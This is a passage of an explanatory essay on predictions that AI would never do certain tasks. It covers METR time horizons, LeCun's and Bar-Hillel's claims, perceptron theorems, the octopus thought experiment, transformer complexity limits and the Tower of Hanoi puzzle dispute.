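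METR's November update also tested judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a task in which models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The objection that ability is not one scale

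These uneven results raise a doubt about what the vertical axis of METR's chart measures. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that AI need not progress in a line from narrow skills to human-level ability and then beyond it. She describes "savant systems", which far exceed people at some tasks and fall well below them at others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) extends her argument, defining intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no natural way to weight them. Equally reasonable weightings could rank a chess program above or below a self-driving car. If intelligence has no single scale, the exponential growth in METR's chart can't be growth in intelligence.

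METR accepts much of this. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, although it has found similar exponential trends in several fields. One advantage of the measure over an invented index is that hours of human work have a meaning outside the test. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for comparing very different tasks. But it notes that some simple spatial problems are quick for people and hard for AI, and that AI can quickly do other tasks that would take a person an extremely long time.

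Even on a single scale, equal distances may not represent equal improvements. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI ability works like temperature, where one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter, so claims that progress is exponential have no secure basis. Nguyen and Fithian found a clear example in METR's data. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relationship between length and difficulty could change again for tasks longer than any that METR had tested.

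Defenders of the chart can reply that a common factor still predicts much of an AI system's performance. Nguyen and Fithian's model gives each system one number for its ability, and after rescaling, these numbers match METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). This is weaker support than it looks, because both sets of figures come from the same software tasks and Nguyen and Fithian assume that one number per system is enough. Two other findings give better support. Nguyen and Fithian find that the time a task takes humans predicts AI success well across METR's tasks as a whole, and Ruan and colleagues find that a few dimensions account for most differences in benchmark scores. Outside software, the evidence is mixed. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which human time predicted success poorly, one on understanding video and another on a broad range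 of work tasks.

A forecaster can extrapolate from the tasks METR measures to other tasks if AI performance on both has improved together and will continue to do so, even if intelligence isn't a single ability. This is reasonable to expect for well-specified software work. There is much less reason to expect it for choosing a research direction, because success there is slow to appear and hard to define, so developers can't easily train for it.

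Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument also counts against dismissing AI because of its strange mistakes. A change to a photograph that is invisible to a person can make an image-recognition program misidentify what the photograph shows. Critics have taken such errors as proof that these programs understand nothing. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack intelligence. If abilities come in unfamiliar combinations, a system's failure at something easy is poor evidence about what else it can do.

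## Predictions that a model trained only on text would always fail

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that a machine trained only on text would never learn certain very simple facts, however large it became. Unlike a scaling law, which predicts how one future model will perform, his claim sets a limit on every text-trained model that anyone could build. Testing can't prove such a claim, but a single text-trained model that reliably gets one of those facts right would refute it.

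### An object on a table

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, LeCun gave the example of someone putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Any listener knows that the object will move too, but LeCun said "there's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this". He concluded that a machine trained on text, even "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", is "never gonna learn about this".

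LeCun objected to training language models only on text. Babies spend months watching how objects behave before they can do much themselves, and he believed that text contains only a tiny part of what they learn. He pointed to Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades writing down everyday facts for a computer in the hope that common sense would emerge. He wanted to train machines to predict what happens next in videos instead. Critics often say that language models only do statistics, but LeCun called that debate pointless and thought intelligence might well be statistics of some kind.

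GPT-4 came out fourteen months later and answered the question correctly. According to OpenAI's report on the model, most of its training data ended in September 2021, before the interview. That makes it less likely that GPT-4 learned the answer from a transcript of the podcast, in which LeCun explains what happens to the object. GPT-4 is still an imperfect test of his claim, because it accepts images as well as text and OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it was trained on.

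Earlier models in the GPT-3 family, which handled only text, give cleaner evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had collected everyday questions that GPT-2 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports in *My Bet* that an advanced version of GPT-3 correctly answered questions from this collection. He also tried a similar new example each time, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had.

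A guess about the table has a good chance of being right, so a tester should vary the question, as Harding and Sharadin do with sums. The tester could ask what happens if the object hangs from the ceiling and barely touches the table, or if someone jerks the table away very fast. A model that adjusts its answers correctly has learned something about the situation, which LeCun's prediction ruled out.

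### Taking the prediction apart

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published a method for assessing predictions about AI in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The assessor first asks what kind of prediction it is, since a date, a plan and a claim of impossibility need different evidence. The assessor then asks how the forecaster arrived at it, for example from a causal model, a trend, similar past cases, a philosophical argument or expert judgement alone. Next, the assessor identifies the unstated assumptions. If the grounds support only part of the prediction, the assessor narrows it to that part and looks for something testable.

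Armstrong and colleagues put little trust in unaided expert judgement about the future of AI. Experts become reliable mainly in fields with quick, frequent feedback, and AI forecasters get very little. LeCun's reputation therefore supports his prediction less than one might expect, so most of the support has to come from his account of how machines learn.

LeCun's account starts from a sound principle, that a machine can't learn what its data gives it no information about. To conclude that a model trained only on text would never succeed, he also had to assume that no text explains why an object on a table moves with the table, and that a fact no text explains can't be learned from text. The first assumption was probably wrong. A standard school physics exercise asks what force carries a crate along when the truck beneath it speeds up. The answer is friction, which also carries the object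 along with the table.

The other assumption matters more, and an example from the same interview counts against it. LeCun asked what could fill the gaps in "the blank is chasing the blank in the savanna". Lions attack larger animals than cheetahs do, so a writer who puts "lion" in the first gap is more likely to put "zebra" in the second, and one who starts with "cheetah" is more likely to continue with "gazelle". LeCun complained that the systems he was describing filled each gap independently and so missed the connection. But a model that writes one word at a time bases each choice on the words before it:

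P(lion, zebra) = P(lion) × P(zebra, given lion)

To predict text well, a model has to learn which animals to group together, and it can do so even if no sentence in its training data compares the prey of lions and cheetahs. Similarly, stories in which someone bumps a table and the coffee spills provide evidence about how objects on tables behave without stating any rule.

A correct answer therefore refutes the claim about the table and the assumption that a machine can learn from text only what some text states explicitly. It doesn't refute LeCun's broader view that text is a poor source of physical common sense. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, which tests models on school physics, gives the example of a model that can describe gravity accurately in words but can't recognise it in a picture made of coloured squares on a grid. The models in that study date from early 2025 or before,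 and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer ones are much better with grids. Even so, a test of verbal questions can't show what a model would do with a picture or a robot's arm.

### "The box was in the pen"

Sixty-two years before LeCun's interview, the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a very similar prediction about machine translation. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) gives the example of a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen," and a translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to decide correctly.

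People easily decide which kind of pen is meant because they know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Bar-Hillel showed that the methods of his time could not use this knowledge, which dictionaries didn't contain. A program that linked "pen" with "inkstand" might correctly choose the writing instrument in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it would also choose it, wrongly, in "The inkstand was in the pen." Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start research on machine translation, had suggested that a word's meaning becomes clear if one can see enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who use what they already know, and that Weaver had wrongly extended it to computers.

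Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". In a sense, people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but said that nobody had seriously proposed how.

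This was a fair description of the field in 1960, but it didn't justify the word "imaginable", because a method that nobody has proposed may still be possible. Elsewhere in the paper he wrote more carefully that he knew of no suitable program and that high-quality automatic translation would not come in "the foreseeable future". He recommended that machines produce drafts for human editors to correct, which was good practical advice for decades. Oettinger (1963), another researcher in the field, agreed with the main outlines of his critique.

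Language models now resolve the sentence about the pen without difficulty. Much as Weaver suggested, they work out the meaning from the surrounding words, but only after training on an enormous amount of other text, which gives them the background knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought someone would have to compile. They still make mistakes. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got 87.5 per cent right on WinoGrande, a large set of puzzles in which everyday knowledge settles what an ambiguous sentence refers to, compared with about 94 per cent for people.

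### A theorem and an intuition about perceptrons

Unlike LeCun and Bar-Hillel, who argued informally, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved theorems in *Perceptrons*. The book is famous largely because readers thought the theorems proved more than they did. A perceptron is a simple machine for recognising patterns. It has many small detectors, each of which checks part of an image for some feature and signals whether the feature is present. The perceptron multiplies each signal by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold.

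One of the theorems shows that a perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small region cannot determine whether a figure is in one piece. For example, a figure might have three long parallel lines, one above another, with a short stroke at each end joining the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. If one stroke goes up and the other down, all three lines are connected. If both go up, the bottom line is separate, and if both go down, the top line is separate.

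Suppose that when both strokes go up, the total is s above the threshold. The right answer is "no", so s must not be positive. Moving the left stroke down changes the total by a, and moving the right one down changes it by b. Either move alone connects the figure, so s + a and s + b must both be positive. Since s is not positive, b must be. No detector covers both ends, so moving both strokes changes the total by exactly a + b. The new total, s + a + b, is therefore positive, and the perceptron outputs "yes" for a figure in two pieces. For example, if s is −1 and a and b are both 2, the total is 3 above the threshold. Minsky and Papert extended the theorem to perceptrons whose detectors can take input from points anywhere in the image, provided that each uses only a limited number of them.

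These results from 1969 still hold. Near the end of the book, Minsky and Papert considered machines with several layers, in which some units take their input from other units, but they had no comparable theorem about them. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to explain that judgement or reject it. According to Liu's guide to the book, this last chapter is mostly interpretation and brief lessons that they wanted readers to draw from the mathematics.

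Many readers missed the difference. Papert (1988) wrote that people had read the book as proof that neural networks were finished as models of the mind, when it had shown "something much less", serious limitations of networks with one layer. By then, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had popularised backpropagation, a method that works out how to adjust the weights in every layer. Today's language models are many-layered networks trained this way. The intuition was partly right, because a one-layer perceptron is guaranteed to learn any pattern it can represent, while backpropagation offers no such guarantee for deep networks, although it turned out to work well enough.

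### The octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known recent argument of this type, set out by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), is about meaning as well as performance. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. They argue that such a system can't learn meaning because its training data contains only one side of the relation, the expressions.

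"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages along an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and at first knows no English, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. It eventually learns to predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

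Bender and Koller allow that O could get through small talk, where a reply only has to sound right. They expect trouble when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks B to build one and suggest improvements. O doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so it can't try out the design. It can send something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that about A's earlier projects. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller think O would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words to real things and then solving a new problem with them.

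Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave GPT-2 a message asking for help against a bear, and its advice was useless. They also gave it "Three plus five equals" and got muddled continuations, from which they concluded that the sum was beyond any pure language model. There was already evidence against this prediction when they presented their paper, "Climbing towards NLU", in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, got every two-digit addition in its test right when the prompt included some worked examples. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears as well, though many of them were also trained on images and human feedback.

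Real models also learn from far more text than O, which has heard only two people talking. A model trained on much of the internet learns from survival guides, accounts of bear attacks and instructions for building catapults. Someone could therefore accept that O would fail and still expect a language model to succeed. Bender and Koller considered whether vastly more text would help and thought it would not, because it would still be only text.

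One reply is that text contains more than form. Programmers often include checks in their code for whether a function returns the right output for a given input, and a reader can learn something from these about what the function does. Bender and Koller conceded this. William Merrill and colleagues proved in 2021 that such checks are enough to learn which expressions mean the same thing in some very simple languages, but not in certain languages where meaning varies with context. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts rather than in a link to an object, and that language models may learn many of these relations.

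Other respondents accept that words have to refer to things, and ask what reference requires. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) defends a conclusion close to Bender and Koller's by comparing language models to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a brain kept alive in a vat. Such a brain could speak fluently, but Putnam argued that its word "vat" would not refer to real vats, because the brain has no suitable connection to them. Yet Putnam also pointed out that his own word "elm" meant elms even though he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, because he had picked it up from a community in which some people could. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2023 that a language model's words may refer in a similar way, since they come from people who have dealt with the things themselves.

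Test scores can't settle this dispute, because the brain in the vat is assumed to be fluent, and more evidence of fluency can't show that its words refer to anything. If Putnam is right about the brain and the comparison holds, a model whose advice saves A from the bear still doesn't mean anything by "bear". If Bender and Koller's account of meaning is correct, their mistake was to expect that a lack of meaning would lead to wrong answers to particular questions. Predicting what a future model will be able to do doesn't require settling the question of meaning.

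### "Never" claims that have not failed

These cases are a biased sample, so they don't show that "never" is always wrong. People remember such predictions because they failed. A claim that no system of some kind will ever do a task can't be confirmed by waiting, so unless someone proves it, it either fails or remains open. A list of settled cases will therefore consist almost entirely of failures, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many of these claims hold up.

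Some predictions of failure have held up when limited to a particular method. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI programs of his day, which followed explicit rules, would soon stall because they could not handle context and ambiguity as people do. Armstrong and colleagues judged that he was largely right about those programs. LeCun called it "basically hopeless" to get common sense by writing down facts one at a time, and nobody has yet shown otherwise. The failure of Cyc, a project that tried this, was weaker evidence about training on ordinary text, because a network that learns from billions of sentences can pick up regularities that no one thought to write down.

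In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus says he still fully stands by his 2019 claim that large language models lack robust models of how events unfold over time. He recalls that LeCun disputed his criticisms of GPT-2 at the time. Correct answers to Marcus's old questions count against his examples, but a model could answer all of them and still lose track of a long, unfamiliar chain of events. To make the claim testable, Marcus would have to say in advance how robust a model has to be.

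LeCun has since broadened his claim. Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence* relays a May 2024 Financial Times interview in which he said language models would never reason and plan as people do, and lacked persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* describes his alternative, systems that learn how objects behave by watching video and then plan their actions step by step. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build such systems, and he still argues that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence.

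LeCun has since made arguments that don't depend on the table. In a March 2024 conversation covered in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he observed that models could pass the bar exam but that no machine could learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can. He also compared the data a model and a child take in. A large language model had trained on about 10^13 tokens, or 2 × 10^13 bytes at two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. That comes to over 10^15 bytes, more than 50 times the model's training data.

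Raw bytes are a poor measure of what a child or a language model learns, because most of what a child sees in one second is nearly the same as in the second before, while text condenses what other people have already noticed. LeCun's point about driving is stronger. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, but their developers needed vastly more than 20 hours of driving data. This supports his view that people learn about the physical world far more efficiently than machines do, but leaves open whether machines can reach the same level with more data.

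LeCun's statement that language models can't reason "in any reasonable definition of the term" now looks wrong if it covers the systems of 2026, which can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. He could reply that he was talking about different models, since developers also train today's systems on images and on problems with checkable answers. That would fairly answer someone who says text alone has proved sufficient. But a claim limited to text-only models is much less useful as a forecast, because the leading companies have stopped building them. Anyone making a forecast about the systems they do build would have to name a task and specify which kinds of training the forecast covers.

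## Proven limits of transformers and the Tower of Hanoi dispute

Minsky and Papert's theorems have modern counterparts for the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and in each layer a process called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token. The model then turns the last layer's output into scores for the next token. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model. A model that must answer in its next token therefore performs no more sequential steps for a question of ten thousand words than for one of ten.

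### What a model can work out in one pass

Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC0. The class is based on circuits in which each unit switches on if enough of its inputs are on. A problem is in TC0 if such circuits can solve it for inputs of every length, using a fixed number of layers and a number of units that grows no faster than some power of the length. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC0, because a circuit can work on all the digits in parallel.

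Other problems seem to require working one step at a time. Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them, and a written list describes a thousand swaps. Most people would find the ball by following it through each swap. They would be acting as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of possible states (here the ball's five possible positions) and changes state with each instruction it reads. A transformer that answers at once can't imitate every such machine on inputs of every length if TC0 is smaller than a related class called NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that it is, but nobody has proved it.

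*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes a similar task in which transformers had to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. In most cases, transformers that didn't write out their steps were right about 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing a number from one to five at random.

The theorem doesn't give the length at which a real model will fail. Merging neighbouring pairs can combine a thousand swaps in ten rounds, because 2^10 is 1,024. If one layer could do one round, a model with fifty layers would have enough depth for about 10^15 swaps, far more than any real prompt would contain. A real model may fail at much shorter lengths because it hasn't learned such an efficient method.

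### What changes when the model can write

Merrill and Sabharwal then asked what a transformer could compute if it wrote intermediate tokens before answering, which is known as chain of thought. The model reads back each token it writes, so every token adds another full pass through the layers. In the cup game, it could write down the ball's position after each swap, so each step would require only the latest position and the next swap.

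The gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, including the cup game |
| About n² | Whether a network of one-way roads connects two towns |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P |

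P contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of n. To prove the last result, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce t written steps of the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps, so both can solve the same problems if t is a power of n. With no limit on the number of written steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

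These proofs idealise the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simpler form of attention than real models use and slightly change how the model rescales its internal numbers. The proofs also show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

Transformers can also add sequential steps without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which pass their internal results through the same layers repeatedly. Earlier work found that these can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations.

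One could have argued strongly in 2020 that no transformer, however large, could follow an arbitrarily long cup game in a single pass. But the TC0 limit no longer applies to the same model once it is allowed to write down its working, so the argument doesn't show that language models can't play the game. Similarly, the 8-bit adder could return 300 after a short program used its arithmetic unit twice.

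### Apple's puzzle experiments

Companies now train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, so the TC0 limit doesn't apply to them. The remaining question is how long a procedure they can carry out in practice without a mistake. In June 2025, a group at Apple reported that the models' accuracy fell to zero on puzzles that a patient person could solve by following a simple rule.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg to spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. If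 M(n) is the number of moves,

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

Since one disk takes one move, M(n) is 2^n − 1. Three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767.

In the other puzzles, the models had to swap two rows of checkers, rearrange stacks of blocks, and take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor could be with another actor's agent unless their own agent was there too. The researchers tested five reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move failed the attempt.

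On the smallest puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did at least as well as the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds solved none of the large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write less reasoning, though it usually had plenty of tokens left.

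Shojaee and colleagues were most surprised that giving the models the recursive method in the prompt made almost no difference. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. They thought the models had probably seen fewer large river-crossing puzzles in training. They concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

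### Output limits and impossible crossings

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the design of the tests had caused the failures. Lawsen, who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, estimated that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens. By this estimate, a full answer for fifteen disks would take about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. Twelve disks would take about 41,000, within the limit, but thirteen would take about 82,000, so a model was bound to score zero on thirteen or more disks however well it reasoned.

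The objection about the river crossing was even more damaging. The experiment included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. These have no solution, but the program still marked the models wrong for not solving them.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than twelve disks. They pointed out that the main result still held, because the models had already failed on smaller puzzles. A tower of eight disks takes only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and most models failed the river crossing at three pairs.

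Lawsen had accepted that the models failed well below the token limit, and suggested that they were choosing to cut their answers short. In one repeat of the test, a model had written that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, such an answer is poor evidence of inability, since the model has stopped trying to list the moves. But stopping early can't explain most of Apple's results, because the checking program recorded the first wrong move, which for eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50. An illegal move at that point is a mistake even if the model would have cut its answer short later.

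Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the solution for fifteen disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that standard programs for the puzzle are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without working anything out. They compared the exercise to a student using software in an integration exam. The objection is fair if the aim is to test reasoning, but Lawsen's result is more useful to someone who just wants the puzzle solved, since they can run the program.

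### Many small mistakes

A sudden fall to zero doesn't require a sudden loss of ability, because small errors compound over many moves just as they do over the digits of a long sum, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If the errors are independent, the chances of solving the whole puzzle are:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
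| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% |

With 99 per cent accuracy per move, the success rate collapses at about the puzzle size where Apple's models failed. Making a tenth as many errors delays the collapse by only about three disks, so a large improvement in reliability would look small on a chart of success rate against number of disks.

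Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its highest-scoring token, its accuracy still collapsed, and was slightly lower on eight disks than with random choice. This rules out random choice as the main cause. But the highest-scoring token can be wrong, so the model's own errors could still build up.

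Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors grow with the length of the task until one of them changes the output. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would fail, and told the model exactly which disk to move, based on the move number in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and the last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third disk moves. The models' accuracy still collapsed on long sequences.

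Their formula for accuracy, a, has two adjustable numbers. One, r, is a rate of internal noise, and the other is the number of directions in which an error can push the output. With two directions, the formula for a task of length c becomes

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is about 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at 100 and 22 per cent at 200. Curves of this type fitted most of the results well. They did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. They did fit once the prompt specified which method to use.

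Raju and Netrapalli found that a different assumption about how errors accumulate fitted about as well, so the good fit doesn't prove that noise in attention is the cause. (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.) But their account explains Apple's most surprising result, that telling models the method didn't help. If a model already knows the method and makes mistakes while carrying it out, being told the method won't prevent them.

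Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out prior knowledge by also supplying a method for the checkers puzzle, which they thought was less familiar. The method didn't help there either, but it was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to find its way past dead ends. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better design for both puzzles. It supplies the best strategy and asks for the position after each move as well as the move itself, so researchers can tell whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

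In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again found that accuracy fell abruptly. They expected a model that really follows a procedure to get worse gradually, so they took the abrupt falls as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But the calculation behind the table above, which comes from their paper, shows that the accuracy of a model following the right procedure with a small, constant error rate also falls abruptly. Their finding that improvement on one puzzle didn't carry over to others supports their conclusion better.

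All six models date from 2025. No one seems to have published a repeat with the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how many disks GPT-6 Astra could manage without running a program.

### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

Apple's experiments couldn't show that every future model would fail. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have formally proved something much more general, that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is computationally intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic amount of computing power would be enough.

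Their argument imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behaved in them. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B_s is the set of appropriate behaviours and B is the set of all possible ones. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are appropriate, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The program has to beat guessing by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some inverse power of their size, n.

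The proof compares Ingenia's task with a problem already known to be intractable. The problem is to decide from labelled examples whether a short, fast program can predict every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. If Ingenia had a quick method that worked on any data, she could run it on these examples and check whether the resulting program beat chance. This would quickly solve an intractable problem, so no such method can exist.

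Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the problem lies in the words "any data". The proof requires a method that works on almost any pattern of examples that a computer could generate quickly, including the output of codes designed to be unbreakable. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is far more regular. Chess players, for instance, almost always make legal moves. The proof therefore doesn't show that human data is impossible to learn from, even if some other data is.

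Guerzhoy supports this by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step works as before, but the conclusion is now that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. The same substitution would "prove" that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

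Van Rooij and colleagues argued that Ingenia's ideal conditions make her task easier than a real engineer's, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy answers that these conditions make her task easier in some ways but harder in another, because her method must cope with arbitrary data. The result therefore sets no minimum on the difficulty of the real task.

A defender of the proof might say that human behaviour includes some of the hard cases, because people can carry out complicated algorithms. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that their written working could be part of the training data, which might make the algorithms much easier to learn. Any repair of the proof would also need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to account for how some network designs suit some kinds of data, as convolutional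 networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible.

Language models already predict human writing far better than chance. This suggests that writing isn't one of the hard cases, but it doesn't show that a machine could learn all other human behaviour.

### Which system, which task, which resources

Anyone who says that AI cannot do something should specify the system, the task and the resources it may use. "Language models can't solve the Tower of Hanoi" specifies only part of the task. The evidence supports the more specific claim that the reasoning models Apple tested almost never list every move for ten disks correctly when writing a single answer of up to 64,000 tokens without running any code. Readers can then see that the claim might not apply to a more reliable model, or to one that is asked for a program instead of a list or allowed to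 run that program.

A proof may cover every system of a given kind, but only under its own assumptions. Anyone applying it to a real model has to check that the model answers in the way the theorem assumes and that its data and task match the theorem's. A test of existing models needs no such check, but it gives much weaker grounds for claiming that systems of that kind can never do something.

These questions also help with newer claims. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. The claim covers any model that anyone could build, with or without a computer, so more resources wouldn't help. The task is intelligent behaviour in open-ended environments, where the past may be a poor guide to the future. The argument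 depends on how well a machine has to perform. If it must predict a person's behaviour exactly, the claim may be true, but people can't do that either. If it only has to do a job as well as a person, a proof would have to show why an imperfect model of the world is enough for people but could never be enough for a machine.

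## Perfect play in chess and Go

A perfect chess player is an idealised system that we can define exactly, though nobody can build one. The rules stop players from repeating moves for ever, so chess is finite and every position has a fixed value: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can hold a draw. Working backwards from finished games determines these values. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that player wins, lost if every move leads to a position the opponent wins, and drawn otherwise. A perfect player never makes a move that lowers the value of its own position.

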